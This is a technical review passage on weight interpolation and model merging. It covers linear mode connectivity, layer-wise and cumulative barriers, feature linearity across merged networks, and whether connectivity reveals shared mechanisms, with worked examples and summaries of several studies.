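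The nearest expert may still be far away, however, and these experts are themselves only 30% of the way to the fine-tuned networks. For the smaller transformer, Chen and colleagues list an average accuracy of 90.5% for the eight fine-tuned networks, 70.1% for task arithmetic and 65.8% for plain averaging. This ordering is consistent with dilution, since plain averaging of eight networks keeps only an eighth of each task vector. Their own method, which identifies each input's likely task from its features and gives that task's vector more weight, raised accuracy to 85.0%.

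### Feature drift and what it measures

Other research on merging treats differences between features as damage. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) introduced the term *representation bias* for the distance between a merged network's final-layer features and those of the individual network for the same task. *SurgeryV2* (2024) reports that this bias is smaller with AdaMerging, which learns how much weight to give each network, than with task arithmetic or plain averaging.

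Drift from a source network is not evidence against cross-task linearity. If the midpoint's feature is exactly the mean of A's and B's, it differs from A's by half the difference between A's and B's features. In the earlier example with features $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, a midpoint of $(2, 2)$ has drifted from both sources but equals their average. To test linearity, researchers need to subtract the interpolated features from the merged network's features, but drift studies usually subtract one source's features instead.

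Sharma, Padala and Subramanian (2026), in *DARTS*, measured feature drift after merging versions of the language model Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics and code. At the final layer, the distance between the merged model's features and those of each source model was often two to three times larger at later tokens than near the start of the text. They attribute this to errors at earlier tokens feeding into later ones, because each token draws on those before it. That is plausible, but the source models might also differ more from one another at later tokens, in which case exact averaging of their features would produce the same pattern. Comparing the merged features with the average of the source features at each token would distinguish the two explanations.

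The growth with position also shows a gap in the T5 evidence. For T5's decoder, which generates the output, Zhou and colleagues used only the features for the first generated token, so their measurements would not include errors that build up over later tokens.

Sharma and colleagues trained small correction modules to reduce the drift of merged features from those of a source model. Reducing drift did not always improve performance. With task arithmetic at $s = 0.7$, the correction cut drift by about 14% on both code and mathematics. The code score rose by 4.9 points, but mathematics accuracy fell from 46.2% to 42.9%. The merged model had already outscored its mathematics source, which reached 39.7%, so moving its features towards that source was not obviously an improvement.

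### Interpolating an instruct model and a reasoning model

Some developers release one version of a language model that answers directly and another that first writes out long reasoning. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, interpolated such pairs. Below, A is the reasoning model, so $\alpha$ is its share of the weights. For the two versions of Qwen3-4B, they report these averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

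| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Accuracy on a straight line between the endpoints | Answers with the marker that opens the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 83.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 85.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 100% |

This average shows almost no accuracy barrier at the three intermediate points, which is better evidence of connectivity than the argument Yang and colleagues give for LMC. They infer LMC from the two models' common origin and a cosine similarity above 0.99 between their weights. But weights with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ by 14% of their length, and a common origin doesn't guarantee that there is no barrier between the models. Their proof also assumes that the low-loss region around the models is roughly convex, which nearly assumes the conclusion.

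They also measured features, but not in a way that tests cross-task linearity. On 50 mathematics problems, they recorded the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which it varied most. Position along that direction correlated with $\alpha$ at 0.974.

A path can have this property and still be curved. If the features at $\alpha$ = 0, 1/2 and 1 were $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$, the first coordinate would rise linearly with $\alpha$, but a straight path would have its midpoint at $(1, 0)$. The accompanying theorem shows only that features change continuously as the weights do. Features also change continuously in the earlier absolute-value networks, whose midpoint outputs zero for every input.

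The last column of the table changes much more abruptly than the hidden states. No answers contained the reasoning marker at $\alpha = 0.3$, and nearly all did at 0.7. Gradual averaging at the output could produce this switch, because the model's choice of token changes quickly once the marker's logit exceeds those of the other tokens.

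## Experiments that interpolate one layer at a time

In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) investigated which layers cause the barrier that can appear when two networks are averaged. They averaged the weights of one layer at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. In most of their networks, averaging any single layer did little harm, even when averaging all the layers together produced a barrier.

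### Layer-wise and cumulative barriers

Start from network A and replace only the weights and biases of layer $\ell$ with $\alpha W_A^{(\ell)} + (1-\alpha) W_B^{(\ell)}$. If $\theta_A^{\ell}(\alpha)$ denotes the weights of the resulting network, the *layer-wise barrier* is

$$\max_{\alpha}\, L\big(\theta_A^{\ell}(\alpha)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big].$$

Starting from B instead can give a different barrier for the same layer.

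When only one layer is interpolated, the line has a trained network only at $\alpha = 1$, rather than at both ends as when all layers are interpolated together. At $\alpha = 0$ the network is a hybrid, with one layer from B and the others from A. The maximum in the definition includes this hybrid, but Adilova and colleagues mostly measured the loss at $\alpha = 1/2$. They were interested in federated learning, in which several devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the weights. So when they report no layer-wise barrier, they mean that moving one layer halfway to B does not noticeably raise the loss. They attribute differences of about 2% to randomness in training.

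The *cumulative barrier* is the corresponding quantity for a group of layers, measured at the midpoint. If the group contains every layer, it is the ordinary barrier at the midpoint.

Both definitions compare the loss with the mean of A's and B's losses, which can be misleading if those two losses differ. If A's loss is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, averaging one layer could triple A's loss to 0.3 without counting as a barrier. Adilova and colleagues warn about this problem.

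### Image classifiers and language models

Adilova and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They removed batch normalization, which is known to affect averaging. In one setup the two networks differed only in batch order, and in another only in their initial weights. In two others, each network had its own share of the training data, with either the same mix of classes or a different one. Every 20 passes, they averaged one layer at a time and measured the training loss. Averaging the full networks produced a loss barrier in every setup, but averaging any single layer did not.

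They also trained small GPT-like language models with 12 layers on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured the barriers on test data. Most layers again had no barrier, but some of the early ones did when the networks started from different weights and were trained with a small learning rate. The last layer also had a barrier, which was as large as the full network's when the layer shared its weights with the first, as in many language models, and smaller when it didn't. Averaging a shared matrix presumably changes both the first and last layers, so it isn't really a single-layer test.

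Sharing can't explain the barriers in Pythia, a family of language models that keep the two layers separate. Adilova and colleagues compared pairs with the same architecture but different training data, at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The smaller models had substantial barriers at the last layer, but the largest did not. In the 70-million-parameter pair, the relative barrier for that layer grew from zero at the first of eight checkpoints to 8.9 in one direction and 9.6 in the other at the seventh. Most values inside the transformer blocks stayed below 1, but many were between 0.2 and 0.6. These results support the paper's conclusion that single-layer barriers are insignificant "compared to the full model barrier" better than its claim that deep networks have none.

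### Groups of layers

To see how the full barrier builds up, Adilova and colleagues averaged the layers of ResNet18 cumulatively, starting from either the input or the output. The barrier came from the middle layers. They checked this by averaging random groups of layers and sliding windows of four, five or seven neighbouring layers. When they averaged layers from both ends first, they could average more layers before a barrier appeared. The pattern was similar in VGG11, and in ResNet18 it did not depend on how they divided the training data.

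Which layers caused the barrier depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, the middle layers caused it whether or not the networks shared their initial weights. At 0.001, networks with different initial weights also had barriers in the early layers.

One reason many harmless averages add up to a harmful one may be that the signal fades a little at each layer. Suppose networks A and B each have ten layers of weights and copy a positive input to their output. A passes the signal through the first neuron of every hidden layer, B through the second, and all the weights they use are 1. Averaging one layer of A with the same layer of B halves A's output. Averaging all ten layers leaves two paths, each scaled by $(1/2)^{10}$, so the output is about 0.2% of the input. Ito and colleagues propose that the signal fades similarly in very wide networks, where rescaling the output can repair the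 loss. But fading can't be the whole explanation for ResNet18, because in this example the damage from averaging some of A's layers depends only on how many are averaged, not on whether they are in the middle.

Knowing which layers cause the barrier did not help with federated learning. In one test, Adilova and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among several local networks, with classes distributed very unevenly, and averaged only some of the layers during training. Average test accuracy was 94.2% when they averaged the middle layers, 92.4% when they averaged all the other layers, and 91.8% with no averaging. They treat these results as nearly identical because accuracy varied by around 8%. Averaging every layer gave 24.2%. The networks kept training after each average, though, so their layers could adapt to one another, and a barrier measured after training doesn't capture this.

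### The convexity theorem

Adilova and colleagues prove that the squared-error loss of a deep linear network is a convex function of $\alpha$ when only one layer is interpolated. A deep linear network multiplies the input by one matrix after another with no ReLU in between.

With all the other layers fixed, the network's output changes linearly with $\alpha$. It can be written as $P + \alpha Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ don't depend on $\alpha$. For targets $Y$, the loss is then

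$$L(\alpha) = \|Y - P - \alpha Q\|^2,$$

with second derivative $2\|Q\|^2$, which is never negative. The argument fails if several layers change together, because their matrices multiply one another and the output then contains higher powers of $\alpha$.

They conclude that there are no barriers in layer-wise interpolation. But convexity only guarantees that

$$L(\alpha) \le \alpha L(\text{A}) + (1-\alpha) L(\text{A with one layer from B}).$$

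The theorem does not bound the loss of the hybrid network on the right. For example, take a network with two weights and loss $(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$, which Adilova and colleagues also use for illustration. Let A have weights $(2, 0.5)$ and B have $(0.5, 2)$.

| Network | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Both weights averaged | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.316 |
| A with $w_1$ averaged | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
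| A with $w_1$ from B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| A with $w_2$ averaged | 2 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| A with $w_2$ from B | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Both single-layer lines are convex, as the theorem requires, and the loss at each midpoint is a quarter of the loss at the hybrid end. But A and B both have zero loss, so both layers have a barrier under the paper's definition. Averaging only $w_2$ gives seven times the loss of averaging both weights, because a decrease in $w_1$ no longer offsets the increase in $w_2$. Starting from B reverses the roles of the two weights. Adilova and colleagues also note that one of the two layers has a high loss in their example, and that this matches some of their experiments on nonlinear networks.

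The same reasoning applies to the last layer of an ordinary classifier or language model. If only that layer changes, the features entering it stay fixed and the logits change linearly with $\alpha$, so the cross-entropy is convex too. Yet the small Pythia models had a large barrier at this layer. By convexity, taking the last layer entirely from the other model must raise the loss at least twice as much as the midpoint does.

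### Predicting barriers from curvature

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, estimate barriers from the curvature of the loss at A and B. If both networks are at a minimum, the slope of the loss is zero there, and a second-order approximation gives

$$\text{barrier at } \alpha \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\Delta^\top\big[(1-\alpha) H_A + \alpha H_B\big]\Delta,$$

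where $\Delta$ is the difference between the networks' weights, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the loss at A and B. For a single layer, only that layer's weight difference and its block of each matrix enter the formula. The result is an average over starting from A and starting from B, so it hides any asymmetry between them. In the example with two weights, the formula gives 1.195 for each layer, which is exactly the mean of 0.141 and 2.25.

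At the midpoint, the barrier for the full network is a sum over pairs of layers,

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{\ell, m} \Delta_\ell^\top H_{\ell m}\, \Delta_m,$$

where $H$ is the mean of $H_A$ and $H_B$. The terms with $\ell = m$ are the single-layer barriers. The others describe how changes in different layers interact, and single-layer tests can't detect them. In the two-weight example, the single-layer terms add up to 2.39 and the interaction subtracts 1.125. The predicted full barrier is therefore 1.27, four times the true value of 0.316. The single-layer predictions are exact because the loss is quadratic in each weight separately, but it isn't quadratic in both together.

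The interaction can also be positive. At a minimum of the loss, there is no downward curvature, so the full barrier of a network with $n$ layers is at most $n$ times the total of its single-layer barriers. If each of ten layers had a barrier of 0.01, the total would be 0.1, but the full barrier could be as high as 1. This could explain why ResNet18 has a full barrier but no noticeable single-layer ones. Singh and colleagues write out the formula for arbitrary groups of layers but report predictions only for single layers and full networks, so they leave the buildup in the middle layers unexplained.

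The single-layer formula predicted the measured barriers fairly well on ResNet18 without batch normalization, with the curvature calculated over the entire training set. In further tests on ResNet20, the prediction needed both the curvature and the distance between the weights. However, the formula was applied throughout training, when the slopes it leaves out are not zero.

Singh and colleagues' predictions for full networks were roughly the right size. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai found much larger errors with a similar approximation, but they studied independently trained networks after weight matching. The two results are compatible because Singh and colleagues used spawned networks, which are probably closer together.

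### Random directions as a control

A layer might have no barrier simply because the loss is insensitive to any change of that size. To check this, Adilova and colleagues compared moving a layer towards B with moving it the same distance in a random direction.

The vision experiments used three pairs of transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair started from the same weights and had the same randomness in training. They differed in learning rate and data augmentation, in learning rate alone, or in the use of sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours regions where the loss is flat. Almost every layer could move halfway towards the other network without a barrier. The most sensitive layers were early attention and feed-forward layers. The output layer was not particularly sensitive, unlike in the language models.

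Random changes of the same size raised the loss much less than changes towards the other network did. The loss rose more slowly when the network being changed was the flatter of the two. A layer-wise barrier therefore partly measures how robust that network is, not just how compatible its weights are with the other network's.

The ResNet18 results were similar. Completely replacing certain layers with the other network's raised the loss, but random changes of the same size did not. These layers have no barrier at the midpoint, but they would have one if it were measured as the maximum, as in the definition. Adilova and colleagues also made the random change to each layer as large as the distance between the two full networks. Changing a layer then gave a high loss in only one case, so the size of the change alone does not explain the sensitivity to the direction toward the other network.

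Random directions are a weak control. If the loss is steep along only ten directions out of a million, a random direction has on average 1/100,000 of its squared length along those ten. A second trained network's weights could differ much more along the steep directions, because those directions affect the output. The control therefore shows that the direction towards B is unusual, but not why.

Kiss and colleagues ran this control on whole networks and found that a small step in a random direction barely changed accuracy. When they continued to five times the distance between the aligned networks, accuracy eventually fell sharply. In a stricter control, they kept the size of each weight change but randomly reversed the sign of about half of them. A step of one tenth of the way then lowered accuracy by 0.077 points on average, compared with 0.002 points for a random direction. Both effects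 are tiny, but the difference suggests that it matters which weights change most. Applying the stricter control to single layers would help separate that effect from the effect of moving specifically towards B.

In a smaller experiment, Adilova and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on MNIST, saved their weights after every pass through the data, and added noise in different directions. When they added noise to the full networks, noise along the line to the average raised the loss most. When they added it to one layer at a time, noise along that line had a noticeable effect only in the first layer, but noise perpendicular to all the saved weights was harmful in every layer. The saved weights span at most 102 directions, so nearly all random noise is close to perpendicular to them. The harm in every layer therefore seems to contradict the finding that random changes to single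 layers of the larger networks are harmless. One possible reason is that the noise could be as large as 10, regardless of how far apart the two networks' layers were.

### Low-loss paths built layer by layer

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, use the idea to build curved paths between independently trained networks without reordering neurons. Their method starts at A and repeats four steps:

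1. Move the weights of selected layers slightly towards B's.
2. Rescale each moved layer to restore the variance of its weights, since averaging unrelated weights shrinks it.
3. Train the network briefly, until the loss falls below a threshold or a limit on training steps is reached.
4. Rescale the weights again and use the result as the next point on the path.

The method usually starts by moving layers near the input, then adds more until it moves the whole network. It therefore mostly moves groups of layers rather than one at a time. For ResNet18, it starts with a phase that moves every layer together.

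Tian and colleagues connected ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with a maximum training loss of about 0.04, which more tuning reduced to below 0.006. The similarity between the original networks' weights was close to zero in every layer, so the networks did not just happen to be near each other. The method also worked on several newer architectures, including a compact transformer. For the three main architectures, the team repeated the experiment on at least ten pairs and got consistent results.

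They compared their method with AutoNEB, an earlier method that gradually bends the straight line between two networks into a low-loss path. Using AutoNEB's standard settings on ResNet20, they got maximum losses between 0.52 and 1.65. These losses aren't directly comparable with their ResNet18 result, because the networks differ. Their method took 21 hours on the same type of processor, compared with about 6.5 for AutoNEB. In a fairer test, their method connected one pair of compact transformers that AutoNEB had failed to connect, but the loss along the path reached almost 0.3.

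Without the staged movement of layers, the ResNet18 path ran into a barrier and stopped making progress. Without the brief training after each move, the loss rose above 4, worse than the 2.3 of an untrained network. Moving layers in stages therefore helps, but the lines between A's layers and B's do not have low loss unless the other layers adapt along the way. This is consistent with Adilova and colleagues' results, since a complete path has to take every layer all the way to B's weights, not just halfway.

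*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* extends the method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, which matches images with captions. It connects one pair of diffusion models, with training loss below 0.04, and one pair of NanoCLIP models, with training loss below 0.09. The order in which layers move depends on the architecture. For the diffusion model, matching layers from the two halves of the network move in the same stages, from outermost to innermost. For NanoCLIP, the method adds two blocks of the image network for every layer of the text network.

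The order of the layers made little difference, since moving them in forward order raised the average training loss by only 0.002 in each model. Moving all the layers together more than doubled the average loss for NanoCLIP but raised it only from 0.025 to 0.031 for the diffusion model. Some of these comparisons stopped before the path was complete, so a larger difference could have appeared later.

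Some networks on these paths performed worse than others despite their low training loss. ResNet18's test loss rose along its path. The diffusion model's training loss stayed about the same, but its images generally scored worse on a standard quality measure in the middle of the path than at the ends.

### Two meanings of "layerwise"

Adilova and colleagues call the absence of layer-wise barriers *layer-wise linear mode connectivity*. Despite the similar name, this property differs from LLFC. They test for it by changing one layer's weights and measuring the loss of the whole network, whereas a test of LLFC changes every layer's weights and compares the features at each layer.

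Two networks can satisfy LLFC and still have layer-wise barriers. Suppose a network has one non-negative input $x$, two hidden ReLU neurons, and one output that should equal $x$.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | $x$ |
| B | (3, 1) | (1, −2) | $x$ |
| Both layers averaged | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | $x$ |
| A with input weights averaged | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | $2x$ |
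| A with output weights averaged | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

The midpoint network has hidden feature $(2x, x)$, the average of $(x, x)$ and $(3x, x)$, and gives the correct output. Every other $\alpha$ also gives the corresponding weighted average and the correct output, so LLFC holds with $c = 1$ and there is no barrier between the full networks. But averaging either layer alone gives the wrong output for every positive input.

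The reason is that single-layer averaging tests a different combination of weights and features. If only one layer of A is averaged, its incoming features are still A's, so its pre-activations are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} W_A H_A + \tfrac{1}{2} W_B H_A.$$

The result depends on how B's weights act on A's features. Commutativity, the condition on weights in the proof of LLFC, constrains only the sum of $W_B H_A$ and $W_A H_B$. At the output layer in this example, these terms are $-x$ and $3x$. Their sum is $2x$, as commutativity requires, but each is far from the correct output of $x$. Their errors cancel when all layers are averaged because the output then includes both terms, whereas averaging one layer includes only one of them.

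Conversely, LLFC can fail even when there are no layer-wise barriers. In the earlier example with three hidden neurons, it fails only because of two neurons that have no effect on the output, and averaging either layer alone leaves the output unchanged. ResNet18 pairs may be a more realistic case. Their layers have no barrier individually, but if averaging all the layers at once raises the error rate above the sum of A's and B's error rates, LLFC can't hold at the output.

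Zhou and colleagues measured clear differences between A's and B's features. Adilova and colleagues nonetheless cite LLFC as evidence that linearly connected networks have similar features in every layer.

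## Does feature connectivity reveal a shared mechanism better than the loss does?

Feature measurements contain more information than a loss barrier does, but they don't establish that two networks share a *mechanism*, meaning that they rely on the same properties of the input and compute their outputs from them in the same way. Simple examples show that averaging two networks' weights can also average their features even when their mechanisms differ.

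### What features could add

LLFC compares a whole vector at every layer for every input, so a match is harder to get by accident than a low loss barrier. For example, two unrelated vectors of 512 ReLU activations, with pre-activations drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on zero, have a cosine similarity of about 0.32, whereas a perfect match would give 1. This example overstates the advantage, because trained features mostly vary along far fewer than 512 directions. Zhou and colleagues found that these features have approximately low rank.

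Feature mismatches can also help locate a difference between A and B. If the interpolated features match the average up to layer 4 but depart from it at layer 5, layer 5 is a good place to look. Later layers are less informative because they inherit the error. Computing $(W_A - W_B)(H_A - H_B)$ at each layer avoids this problem because it uses only A's and B's own features. A full-network barrier doesn't identify a layer, and layer-wise barriers miss interactions between layers.

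### Image classifiers with planted cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on data with artificial cues to test whether barriers reflect mechanisms. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, and its position depended on the class. For CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together indicated the class. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a Fashion-MNIST picture of clothing from the class with the same number. Networks tend to learn such easy cues first, so the share of training images with a cue largely controls what a network relies on.

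They call two networks mechanistically similar if both are invariant to the same changes in the input, meaning that those changes don't increase the loss. Their test images lack the cue, have a random cue, or keep the cue but have a different photograph. The definition covers which properties a network relies on, but not how it uses them or how much it relies on them. A network that relies almost entirely on the cue and one that relies on it slightly are both sensitive to it, so the definition may count them as similar.

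In one experiment, one network was trained with cues and another without them. The straight line between their weights had a loss barrier, even after activation matching. A curved path between them had low loss, but only on the kind of data used to find it. Networks with different mechanisms can therefore be connected by a simple low-loss curve, so such a curve is poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

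They also took networks trained with cues and fine-tuned them on images without cues. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue. If every original training image had a cue, both changes happened even at a small learning rate. This fits the idea that barriers reflect mechanisms, but a larger learning rate also moves the weights further, which could cause both changes.

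Lubana and colleagues then created barriers deliberately. Their method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, uses 2,500 images without cues and adds two terms to the usual loss. The *barrier term* raises the loss on the line between the fine-tuned network and the original. The *invariance term* brings each class's average last-hidden-layer features with the cue closer to those without it. The table gives accuracies for networks originally trained with cues on 70% of the images. When the photograph is random, accuracy is the share of images that the network assigns to the cue's class, so a high value means the network relies on the cue.

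| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, no cue | CIFAR-10, random photograph | CIFAR-100, no cue | CIFAR-100, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 78.6% | 40.3% | 89.8% |
| Barrier and invariance terms | 73.2% | 8.6% | 38.5% | 21.2% |
| Barrier term only | 72.9% | 8.3% | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| Invariance term only | 75.9% | 18.6% | 40.2% | 88.9% |

The barrier term greatly reduced reliance on the cue on both datasets. The invariance term, which compares features, did so only on CIFAR-10. This experiment is better evidence than the learning-rate experiment because the researchers manipulated the barrier itself. But a barrier does not determine which new mechanism replaces the old one. On Dominoes, networks fine-tuned with only the barrier term scored 74.6% without the cue and 28.2% with it, so they had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated.

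### What a barrier proves about mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks can't be linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, their mechanisms must differ. Equivalently, networks with similar mechanisms can always be linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. The conjecture doesn't imply that connected networks have similar mechanisms, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that some don't.

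The proof presented as support for the conjecture covers a simplified case and establishes part of the converse. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose output is the mean of their ReLU neurons. If the loss is zero everywhere on the line between A and B, the output for each training input must stay constant as $\alpha$ changes. Each neuron's activation is a convex function of $\alpha$, and convex functions can add up to a constant only if each one is a straight line. For a ReLU, this means the pre-activation can't have opposite signs in A and B. So zero loss along the line implies weak additivity.

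Lubana and colleagues then argue that if A and B rely on cues of different complexity, no reordering of neurons can make the two networks activate the same ones. They measure a cue's complexity by how many linear pieces a network needs to separate the classes using it. They assume, but do not derive in detail, that this complexity determines how often each neuron is active.

The same argument shows that zero loss along the line also implies LLFC with $c = 1$. First-layer pre-activations always average exactly, so weak additivity makes the hidden features average too, and the output layer is identical in both networks. In this simplified case, testing for LLFC therefore can't reveal any difference in mechanism that testing for LMC misses on the same data.

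Experiments on networks of this kind with 512 hidden neurons agreed with the theory. When a simple and a complex cue both predicted the class, networks learned only the simple one. These networks could be linearly connected to networks trained on the simple cue alone, but not to networks trained on the complex cue alone, even after reordering. Two networks trained on the complex cue could be connected after reordering.

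### Text classifiers that generalize differently

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied differences that arose without planted cues. They compared networks fine-tuned from BERT, a pretrained language model. Networks trained for the same task differed only in random seed. The researchers inferred each network's mechanism from its answers to specially designed test sentences.

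One task was MNLI, in which a network labels whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 networks for this task came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which reports that they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two of these networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. The diagnostic test, part of the HANS dataset, uses pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the lawyer". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a network that relies on shared words will label it as if it does.

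Juneja and colleagues used the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks, instead of the ordinary barrier. They measured these gaps on ordinary validation data and used them to divide the networks for each task into two clusters. They did the same for QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and CoLA, where it is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

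| Task and measure | Ordinary data: larger cluster | Ordinary data: smaller cluster | Diagnostic data: larger cluster | Diagnostic data: smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the most convincing. The 12 networks in the smaller cluster were nearly as accurate as the others on ordinary data, but much worse on the diagnostic sentences. They tended to do better than the others on a different part of HANS, which penalizes relying on grammatical phrases that the two sentences share. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses syntax, while the smaller one treats a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Even the larger cluster scored below chance on the diagnostic sentences, so it also relies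 on shared words, though less.

The other tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the clusters differed by 7 standard deviations of the larger cluster on ordinary data but only 2.4 on the diagnostic data, so the clusters may reflect general quality more than mechanism. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one of the 48 networks.

The type of barrier used for clustering also mattered. On MNLI, Juneja and colleagues correlated each network's position relative to the two clusters with its diagnostic accuracy. The correlation was −0.49 when they clustered by the ordinary barrier. When they clustered by the convexity gap, it was −0.65 on half the usual number of examples and stronger on the full number. But clustering by the plain distance between the networks' weights predicted the diagnostic results about as well. Networks fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining,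 had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

Neuron order probably doesn't explain these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, the best ordering they found was the original one.

Lubana's and Juneja's teams both measured loss and accuracy along the line, not features, so their results test loss connectivity rather than LLFC itself. But if LLFC holds at the output with $c = 1$, the usual classification loss can't have a barrier, so the pairs with loss barriers must violate that version of LLFC. The proportional version is harder to rule out. The MNLI networks have error rates of about 16%, so Lemma 1 allows an error rate of up to 32% on the line between them, and a pair could have a large accuracy barrier and still satisfy this version.

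### Different mechanisms with averaged features

Suppose a linear model computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where the cues $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in the data. Model A has weights $(1, 0)$ and model B has $(0, 1)$, so A relies on the first cue and B on the second. The output is linear in the weights, so averaging the weights averages the outputs exactly, and LLFC holds for any two such models on any data. The loss is also constant along the line between A and B, so LMC holds. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about LMC for linear systems in general.

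In this model, LLFC does not reveal the difference between A and B, even on inputs where the cues disagree. For the input $(1, -1)$, A outputs 1, B outputs −1 and the midpoint outputs 0, which is exactly their average. Comparing A's and B's outputs directly does reveal the difference.

A hidden layer changes the result. Suppose each network computes the same weighted sum of the two cues, passes the sum through one ReLU neuron and its negative through another, and outputs the first activation minus the second.

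| Input | A's hidden feature | B's hidden feature | Average | Midpoint network's hidden feature | Outputs of A, B and midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 1, −1, 0 |

When the cues agree, A and B have identical features, so LLFC holds trivially. When the cues disagree, LLFC fails at the hidden layer, but the loss still has no barrier. If the correct output follows the first cue, the squared errors of A, B and the midpoint are 0, 4 and 1, so the midpoint's error is below the average of A's and B's, which is 2. Feature measurements can therefore reveal a difference in mechanism that the loss barrier does not, but in this example only on inputs where the cues disagree.

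Lubana and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a pair, because a network will learn all cues of similar complexity. In the linear example, the two weights receive the same gradient at every step, so training from $(0, 0)$ ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and uses both cues equally. But this also means the difference between the weights never changes, so weights that start unequal stay unequal. For example, a model that starts at $(0.6, -0.1)$ ends at $(0.85, 0.15)$. Different training data can also lead to different mechanisms. If the second cue is random in A's data and the first is random in B's, A will learn to rely on the first cue and B on the second.

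There is also evidence from real networks that were fine-tuned for different tasks and may give different answers to the same input. Averaging the weights of two such networks approximately averages their features, a property called cross-task linearity.

### Shuffled neurons and separate neurons

LLFC can also fail when the mechanism is exactly the same. Shuffling a network's neurons usually breaks both LLFC and LMC, as in the absolute-value example. Lubana and colleagues point out that shuffled copies can realistically arise, because shuffling a network's neurons at initialization and repeating the same training gives a shuffled version of the same solution.

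The obvious remedy is to align the networks' neurons first, although *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* calls reordering "invasive". If a barrier or mismatch remains after alignment, it could still mean only that the search missed a better ordering. Alignment can also hide a real difference. If two cues always agree, activation matching may pair a neuron for the first cue in network A with a neuron for the second cue in network B, because they respond identically. Lubana and colleagues aligned their networks on images without cues and saw no noticeable change when they used images with cues instead. They suspect this is because one network in each pair ignored the cue, so the result may not extend to networks that rely on two different cues.

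Another problem is that in very wide networks, the midpoint's features may add up simply because A and B barely interact. If A and B use separate neurons in every hidden layer and have no biases, LLFC holds at the midpoint with $c = 2^{\ell-1}$, regardless of what the two networks compute.

Other values of $\alpha$ can expose this. At $\alpha = 3/4$, LLFC requires A's features to have three times the weight of B's at every layer. With separate neurons, the ratio at layer $\ell$ is $3^\ell$, which is 243 at the fifth layer. This is the layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity that Ito and colleagues propose for very wide networks.

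Cosine similarity barely reflects the difference. If A's and B's fifth-layer features are perpendicular and equally long, the interpolated feature still has a similarity of 0.95 to the correct average. On the scale that Zhou and colleagues plot, this is 0.05, compared with a baseline of 1 between A and B. Directly estimating how much A and B each contribute would show the difference clearly.

### How much connected networks agree

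*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) presents results from 2022 that seem to contradict the idea that connected networks are similar. Yunis and his colleagues spawned many copies of a network during training. If the copies split late enough, random weighted averages of them almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy. The copies therefore surround a region of low loss, which Yunis calls a *convex hull*.

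They then measured the share of training examples that every copy in a hull classified correctly. In networks that didn't fit the training data perfectly, this share was substantially lower than the average accuracy. It was lower still when they counted only examples that every copy in several hulls classified correctly. Yunis concludes that the copies in a hull are not similar functions. The thesis shows these results only in a plot.

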